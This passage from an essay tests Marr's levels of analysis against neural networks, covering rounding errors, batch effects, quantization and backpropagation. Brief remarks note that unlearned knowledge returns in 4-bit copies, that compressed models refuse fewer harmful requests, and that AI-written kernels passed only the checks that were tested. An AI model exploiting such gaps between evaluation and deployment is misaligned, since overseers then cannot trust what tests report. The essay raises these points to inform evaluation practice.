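Chirimuuta raises a similar worry about evolution. Herbert Simon argued that evolution must build complex organisms from stable, nearly separate parts, as a sensible watchmaker would build a watch. Chirimuuta replies that evolution often gives an existing part a second purpose, which makes the parts depend on each other. Machines that organize themselves, such as deep networks, may also lack the neat structure that made computers a useful comparison for the brain.

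The argument from training is convincing for methods that only compare scores. Evolution strategies produced the network that computes with underflow, and a genetic algorithm produced Thompson's circuit. Backpropagation is different because it doesn't account for rounding. Suppose the machine's output for a weight w is

y = f(w) + e(w),

where f(w) is the exact result and e(w) the rounding error. The true effect of the weight on the loss L is

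L′(y) · (f′(w) + e′(w)), but backpropagation calculates L′(y) · f′(w).

Here e′ means the rounding error's average rate of change over a small range of weights, because rounding errors change in jumps. Backpropagation leaves out e′, the term that would move the weights towards values where rounding does something useful. Networks trained this way are therefore unlikely to find such values except by luck.

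The error still affects y, and y affects the gradient. Suppose f(w) = w, the correct output is 1, and the machine's result is always 0.1 too high. With a squared-error loss, backpropagation calculates a slope of 2(w + 0.1 − 1), which reaches zero at w = 0.9. The trained weight compensates for the error, so on a machine without this error the output would be 0.9. If the errors were random and averaged zero, the weight would settle near 1.

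Backpropagation can therefore tie weights to a particular machine if that machine's rounding errors are consistently in the same direction. Such errors have made GPT-2 training with flash attention fail, but most rounding errors seem to cancel. Engineers have moved trained models from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's without lowering the models' scores, which would be surprising if the weights relied heavily on one chip's errors.

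A more common problem is that training leaves too little margin between the top two logits. Greedy decoding removes small errors much as a logic gate does, but ordinary training does not guarantee a minimum gap. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to add one by penalising near-ties, which made answers more consistent but somewhat less accurate.

Knowledge that a model was trained to forget can return in a 4-bit copy for a similar reason. The unlearning methods that failed this way scored only the full-precision model during training, so nothing required the knowledge to be absent from a compressed copy. An engineer would have included the compressed copy in the specification, and developers can do something similar by training and testing in every format they expect people to use.

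### Are the deviations just performance errors?

One defence of independence borrows Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what speakers know about their language, while performance is what they actually say when they are tired, distracted or short of memory. Marr compared his top level to competence. On this view, a network's equations describe its competence, and a token that changes with the batch size is a performance error, like a sentence a tired speaker leaves unfinished.

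*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* objects that Chomsky's competence differs from Marr's top level, because competence includes rules for producing sentences, whereas Marr's top level, as the post reads it, specifies only which output goes with which input. This objection does little to weaken the defence, because a network's equations are also rules for producing outputs.

A bigger problem is that people could dismiss any inconvenient result as a performance error. A reasonable test is that performance errors should shrink as the machine gets closer to the ideal, and removing them should not make the system worse at its task. Batch effects meet both conditions, since they mostly disappear in FP32 and average scores stay about the same. The underflow network fails the second condition because exact arithmetic would remove the accuracy it gained from rounding.

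### Can the algorithm absorb the details?

Another defence is to add the missing detail to the algorithm. If the equations of the underflow network include flush-to-zero as an activation function, they predict its behaviour correctly. One can do the same for any detail that matters by including the whole hardware configuration in the equations. The hardware then has no effect on the network's behaviour that the equations leave out.

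Without some limit, this makes (c) true by definition. Any hardware detail found to affect behaviour would become part of the algorithm, so no experiment could count against the claim. The addition also replaces the original equations, rather than saving them, with what is in McClamrock's terms a finer-grained description at a lower level.

Some details are still worth adding to the description of the algorithm. Flush-to-zero is one, because it takes one line to describe and any digital machine can follow it. The tokenizer belongs there too. A record of every kernel and batch size used for each token would also help predict an answer exactly, but it might apply to only one server on one occasion. A description of Thompson's circuit would have to include the electrical properties of one corner of one chip.

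In some systems, algorithm and implementation may not be separate levels. Pillow cites the view that they form a single level in analogue computation. In *Marr's levels of analysis and embodied approaches*, Brette adopts the independence of levels as a working method rather than as a hypothesis about perception. He adds that independence fails for theories that define the brain's algorithms in terms of spikes, the electrical pulses of neurons.

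### Is approximate truth enough?

Higher-level explanations are nearly always approximate, so a few exceptions need not refute them. McClamrock sensibly requires an idealized description to be close enough to the system's behaviour in some normal range of working conditions. An adder that overflows only at enormous numbers is still an adder for practical purposes, but one that overflows above 7 probably isn't. McClamrock suspects there is no general rule for how close the description must be.

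Whether a description of a language model can leave out batch size depends on what one wants to predict. In BF16, a prediction based on one batch size is usually right about the next token at another batch size, but over a 1,000-token answer it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

This defence works only for claims that state the conditions under which they hold. For example, the claim that an unlearned model can't recite the Harry Potter novels was roughly true of some models in BF16 and at 8 bits, but false at 4 bits. For explanations of a network's internals, researchers could establish these conditions by using tests of causal abstraction to check the explanation on each version of the network that people use.

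### Do stable averages save independence?

Most changes of kernel, batch size or chip leave average behaviour about the same. This supports a weaker version of (c),

P(behaviour | algorithm, hardware) ≈ P(behaviour | algorithm),

in which hardware may change a particular answer but hardly affects the probabilities. The evidence for this is good, at least for benchmark scores and for kernels that work as intended.

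This is partly because developers check those scores and usually fix or reject a new kernel or number format that clearly lowers them. Average accuracy is therefore a requirement that people enforce on the layer below, as voltage limits are in a logic chip. Behaviour that nobody checks isn't protected in this way. For example, some kernels written by AI agents passed tests of speed and approximate correctness but were not batch-invariant, and some compressed models kept their text quality while refusing far fewer harmful requests.

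Averages can also hide changes in rare behaviour. Suppose a new kernel raised the chance of a dangerous answer from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Dangerous answers would become three times as common, but the average would change by only 0.02 percentage points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect.

### Which cases count against which reading?

| Reading | Cases that count against it | Cases that do not |
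|---|---|---|
| (a) Scientists can study each level separately | Training failures that made sense only after someone examined the rounding | Tokens that change in near-ties |
| (b) The same algorithm can run on different hardware | Analog devices whose weights work only on the device that learned them, in part | Underflow, batch effects, the hardware lottery |
| (c) Hardware adds nothing to prediction once the algorithm is known | Underflow, and batch effects on the exact text | Compiler errors, faulty chips, chat templates, tokenizers |
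| (d) Hardware does not influence which algorithms come to exist | Designs such as Mamba-2, whose developers adapted the equations to the chip | Any change in how a finished model runs |

The cases against (d) are clear, but they do not count against Marr, who rejected (d) himself. They also do not refute the other three readings, because where an algorithm comes from does not determine whether researchers can study it separately, run it elsewhere or predict its behaviour.

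The evidence against (a) is weaker. Researchers could not properly explain the GPT-2 failures or slingshots (sudden jumps in training loss) until they examined the rounding. Someone who studies only the equations can therefore miss the cause of a problem, as Churchland and colleagues would expect. But researchers needed the equations to recognize that something had gone wrong, and Marr never suggested that anyone should stop at one level.

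To refute (b), someone would have to find an algorithm that only one kind of hardware can run. Underflow and batch effects are not examples, because another digital machine can reproduce every rounding step. Analog devices come closer to being examples, but a second device can still learn the same task.

Reading (c) is false if "the algorithm" means the published equations and "behaviour" means the exact output. Compiler errors and faulty chips are defects, and chat templates and tokenizers are part of the algorithm, so none of these is evidence against reading (c).

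Returning knowledge is harder to classify, because quantization changes the weights as well as the number format. If a 4-bit copy runs the same algorithm as the original, returning knowledge is one of the most serious cases against (c). If the changed weights make it a different algorithm, the case doesn't refute (c), but researchers can't assume that what they learned about the original model is also true of the copy.
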